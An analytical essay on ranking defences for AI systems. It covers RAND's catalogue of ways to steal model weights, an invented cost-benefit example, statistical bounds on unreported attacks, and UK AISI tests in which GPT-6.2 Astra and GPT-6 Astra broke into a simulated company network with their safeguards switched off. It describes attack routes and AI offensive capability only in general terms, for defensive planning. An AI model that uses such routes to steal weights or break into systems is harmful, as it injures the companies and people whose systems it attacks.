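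In 2024 Sella Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, found a way to rank attacks without such data. They described 38 ways to steal an advanced model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, including exploiting software flaws, stealing passwords, bribing employees and secretly altering equipment. They gave examples of attackers who had already used such methods, mostly against targets unrelated to AI. They also judged which of five grades of attacker could carry out each method. The lowest grade is one capable amateur with a few days and up to $1,000, and the highest is an operation with about 1,000 specialists, several years and up to $1 billion.

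Judging which attackers could use each route lets a company decide which of them to stop and leave out the routes that only stronger ones could use. A route can also count as well supported before anyone has tried it on an AI company, because the evidence comes from attacks on banks, ministries and software firms. The two leaks of complete models in 2022 and 2023 support this approach, since people got the files by ordinary means. The method's weakness is that it relies on experts' judgments of attackers' abilities, and there have been too few known thefts of weights to check those judgments.

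### A ranking with invented numbers

Even good evidence about an attack doesn't settle whether a defence is worth buying. That also depends on how much damage the attack would do, how much of it the defence would prevent and what the defence costs. An invented company that runs AI agents for its customers has to choose between three defences:

- one against the theft of its access keys, which happens to it several times a year,
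- one against slowdown attacks, which researchers have demonstrated but no criminal is known to have used,
- one against an attack that exists only on paper but would nearly ruin the company.

| Threat | Attacks per year | Loss per attack | Expected loss per year | Share prevented | Loss avoided per year | Cost per year | Loss avoided per $1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen keys (observed) | 4 | $50,000 | $200,000 | 70% | $140,000 | $40,000 | $3.50 |
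| Slowdown (demonstrated) | 0.1 | $1 million | $100,000 | 80% | $80,000 | $40,000 | $2.00 |
| Near-ruin (hypothesised) | 0.005 | $50 million | $250,000 | 50% | $125,000 | $100,000 | $1.25 |

The hypothesised attack has the largest expected loss but ranks last, because its defence is expensive and only half effective. All three defences are worth more than they cost, so the order matters only if the company can't afford them all. With $80,000 to spend, it would buy the first two.

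The figures in the first row come from the company's own records. The 0.5% in the last row is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. At 0.8% a year, the third defence ties with the second, and at 1.4% with the first. Below 0.4%, it isn't worth buying. Two sensible experts could easily differ by more than that about an attack nobody has seen. The middle row is less sensitive to its estimate, but it would move into first place if the chance of a slowdown attack were above 17.5% instead of 10%.

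The order also depends on how long each defence takes to build. Suppose the company plans five years ahead and the first two defences work immediately. If the third takes two years to build, the company pays for five years of it but gets three years of protection.

| Chance of the hypothesised attack per year | Defence works at once | Takes 2 years to build | Takes 4 years to build |
|---|---|---|---|
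| 0.5% | $1.25 (third) | $0.75 (third) | $0.25 (third) |
| 1% | $2.50 (second) | $1.50 (third) | $0.50 (third) |
| 2% | $5.00 (first) | $3.00 (second) | $1.00 (third) |

Putting off slow defences can be a mistake, even though this calculation seems to favour it, because the calculation leaves out what happens to a company that waits. Suppose instead that the hypothesised attack is very unlikely until it hits some other company, and that its chance then jumps to 20% a year for everyone. A company that only then starts to build its defence is exposed for two years. Its expected loss over that time is $20 million, of which a finished defence would have prevented $10 million. Keeping the defence ready costs $100,000 a year, so starting early pays if the chance of such a jump is above about 1% a year.

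If the defence takes six months to build, the amount at stake falls to $2.5 million, and the chance of a jump would have to exceed 4% a year for building it in advance to be worthwhile. If the company could build it in a week, waiting would always be cheaper. The reactive strategy that Barth and colleagues favoured therefore suits defences that can be built quickly, and the case for acting on a hypothesis alone is strongest when the defence takes long to build and the damage is large.

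This shows that the 0.5% is the number worth investigating, although it doesn't make that figure any more reliable. A few weeks of testing might show that the hypothesised attack could not work on the company's system, which would save the company $100,000 a year, or that it worked easily, which might move the defence from last place to first.

### When nobody has reported an attack

The company might try to estimate the uncertain probability from experience. If nobody has reported the attack, how close to zero the estimate should be depends on how many systems people have watched, and for how long.

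Suppose that the chance of an attack on one system in one year is p and that the systems are independent. The chance of seeing no attack in n system-years is then

(1 − p)^n

With n = 300 and p = 1%, this is about 5%. A record of 300 quiet system-years therefore rules out a rate above about 1% a year with 95% confidence. The limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of system-years, so lowering it to 0.1% would require 3,000 quiet system-years, and lowering it to 0.01% would require 30,000.

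The 1% limit is an upper bound on the probability, not an estimate of it. After 300 quiet system-years, someone who began by thinking every probability equally likely would estimate about 0.33%. In the invented example, the third defence would then return $0.83 for each $1, so the company should not fund it. At 1%, it would return $2.50 and rank second. The record is consistent with both probabilities, so it isn't enough to decide whether to fund the third defence.

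If some attacks go unreported, the limit has to be divided by the share of attacks that are reported, which makes it higher.

| Share of attacks that become known | Highest rate that fits a record of no attacks in 300 system-years |
|---|---|
| All | 1% a year |
| Half | 2% a year |
| One in ten | 10% a year |

The lower rows are probably more realistic for attacks on AI. Krawczyk and colleagues write that many attacks go unreported and that people discover others only after a system is in use. Membership inference is so hard to notice that even thousands of system-years without a reported attack would be very weak evidence about how often it happens.

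Independence is also a hard condition to meet. Three hundred companies that used the same language model for one year supply 300 system-years. But an attack that works on one may work on all of them, and if no criminal was interested that year, none of them was really tested. Such a record may provide little more evidence than a handful of independent observations.

The rate can also change. Counting the years without a serious theft through prompt injection up to mid-2025 would have given a very low upper limit on that rate. The limit would have been about right for chatbots that could only produce text, but too low for the agents that came after them.

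### Defences against many attacks at once

The company could avoid some of this uncertainty by buying a defence that doesn't depend on which attack comes, such as Google's system for detecting unusual behaviour of any kind. Suppose a similar system costs $60,000 a year and prevents 40% of the losses from each of the three threats, a smaller share than any of the specific defences would prevent.

It would still avoid $220,000 in losses a year, or $3.67 for each $1 spent, which puts it first. More importantly, it would avoid more than it costs even if the hypothesised attack were impossible. In that case it would avoid $2.00 per $1, and if the chance of the attack were 1%, it would avoid $5.33. It might also stop attacks that nobody has listed, which the calculation values at zero. Once the company has such a system, only 60% of the original losses remain for the narrower defences to prevent.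 The defence against stolen keys still returns $2.10 for each $1, but the one against the hypothesised attack returns only $0.75.

Recent attacks suggest that general security precautions offer substantial protection. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, but noted that "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". According to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026), models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into real companies' systems during tests in the summer, and most of them also used basic means, such as exposed passwords. An organisation could have protected itself against these intrusions without predicting that the intruder would be an AI model.

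The NCSC's advice of 1 December 2026 is of this general kind. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* sums it up as exposing less to the internet and installing patches within hours.

When an attacker gets around a general defence, everything that relied on it is exposed at once, as happened when return-oriented programming got around the hardware rule against running data as code. If the invented company relied only on its detection system, an attacker who learned to look normal would defeat its defence against all three threats. That is a reason to keep some specific defences, particularly against attacks the company could not survive. General defences also usually have side effects. Limiting an agent's permissions makes it less useful, and a company that installs patches within hours has less time to check that they don't break anything.

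### Whether AI shortens the wait

All these calculations assume that a defender knows roughly how long an idea takes to become an attack. AI systems that look for weaknesses themselves may be changing that. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three of OpenAI's models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network's builders had written a threat model, put the design through a security review and left no deliberate way in. A model could therefore succeed only by finding a route they had overlooked or failed to close.

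Two of the three models did so in every completed run. The figures below come from Constantin (2026), *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | No success | No success |

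The institute had spent five months building and securing the network with help from the security firm SpecterOps. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer". No model had completed the institute's test on a small, weakly defended network until April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

According to Constantin, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its earlier tests. This closely resembles the flaw hypothesis methodology of the 1970s. A tiger team needed skilled people for weeks, and the cost of their time limited how many suspected flaws it could check. At $168 a run, a defender or an attacker can check far more.

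Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out several things that made the test easier for the models: the institute had switched off their safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a set-up error gave them a head start. It concludes that the result does not mean anyone can use the public version to break into a real company. A security team might well have noticed an intruder who spent 15 hours on experiments.

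Results on real products support the same conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* covers tests on real software and hardware without planted flaws, and some of the tests required the model to discover a new flaw. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the easy challenges, 30% of the medium ones and 39% of the hard ones, against 14%, 15% and 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any challenges in the top category. Both did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, so the labels are evidently a rough guide to difficulty.

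These are strong signs that AI shortens the first lag, from a suspicion to a working demonstration, when the attack is of a known kind and the question is whether it works on a given system. They are weaker evidence about new classes of attack. A model that finds an unexpected route through a network may have combined familiar techniques, as human intruders usually do. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, makes a similar distinction in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026). Horne expects more incidents, but "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us". Horne thinks the danger is that attackers can now find and exploit long-neglected flaws on a much larger scale.

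The second lag, between a demonstration and its use by attackers, is harder to measure. Defenders have sped up. Horne said that developers had repaired more than a thousand flaws in the Linux kernel in a single month, and that large companies were fixing hundreds in one update. But in September, and again in early November 2026, British officials had not seen a matching rise in attacks. The "marked rise" that the NCSC reported three weeks later was in AI-assisted attacks, so it doesn't show that total attacks rose as much. Attackers were saving development time by using AI frameworks that people had built to test their own defences. They combined these with cheap open models, whose weights anyone can download, or with illegally resold access to other models.

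Attackers can avoid a company's safeguards by using open models, so the time open models take to catch up with the best closed ones roughly limits how long those safeguards can delay an attack. AISI (2026) found that the recent open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro were about as good at cyberattacks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. If it stayed at that level, criminals could expect an open model as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra by the summer of 2027. However, AISI warned that its result did not predict whether open models would repeat the latest jumps in ability, and GPT-6.2 Astra came after that warning.

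Cheaper attacks would also change rankings that depend on the attacker's resources. RAND's lowest grade of attacker has up to $1,000 to spend, which would pay for about six median runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy. Some attack routes that a 2024 ranking limited to well-funded groups may therefore already be open to attackers with less money, although Zero Energy was not an AI company's secure network and an amateur can't buy the version of the model without safeguards.

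Defenders can use the same models to find their flaws first, but they can't always act on what they find. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued in September 2026 that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can, so attacks would probably grow while automated defences struggled to keep up. In the invented example, AI might cut the time attackers need to copy a new method from a year to a few weeks, while the company still needs two years to rebuild its system. News of the first attack would then be less useful to the company, which would have more reason to start rebuilding before that attack happens.
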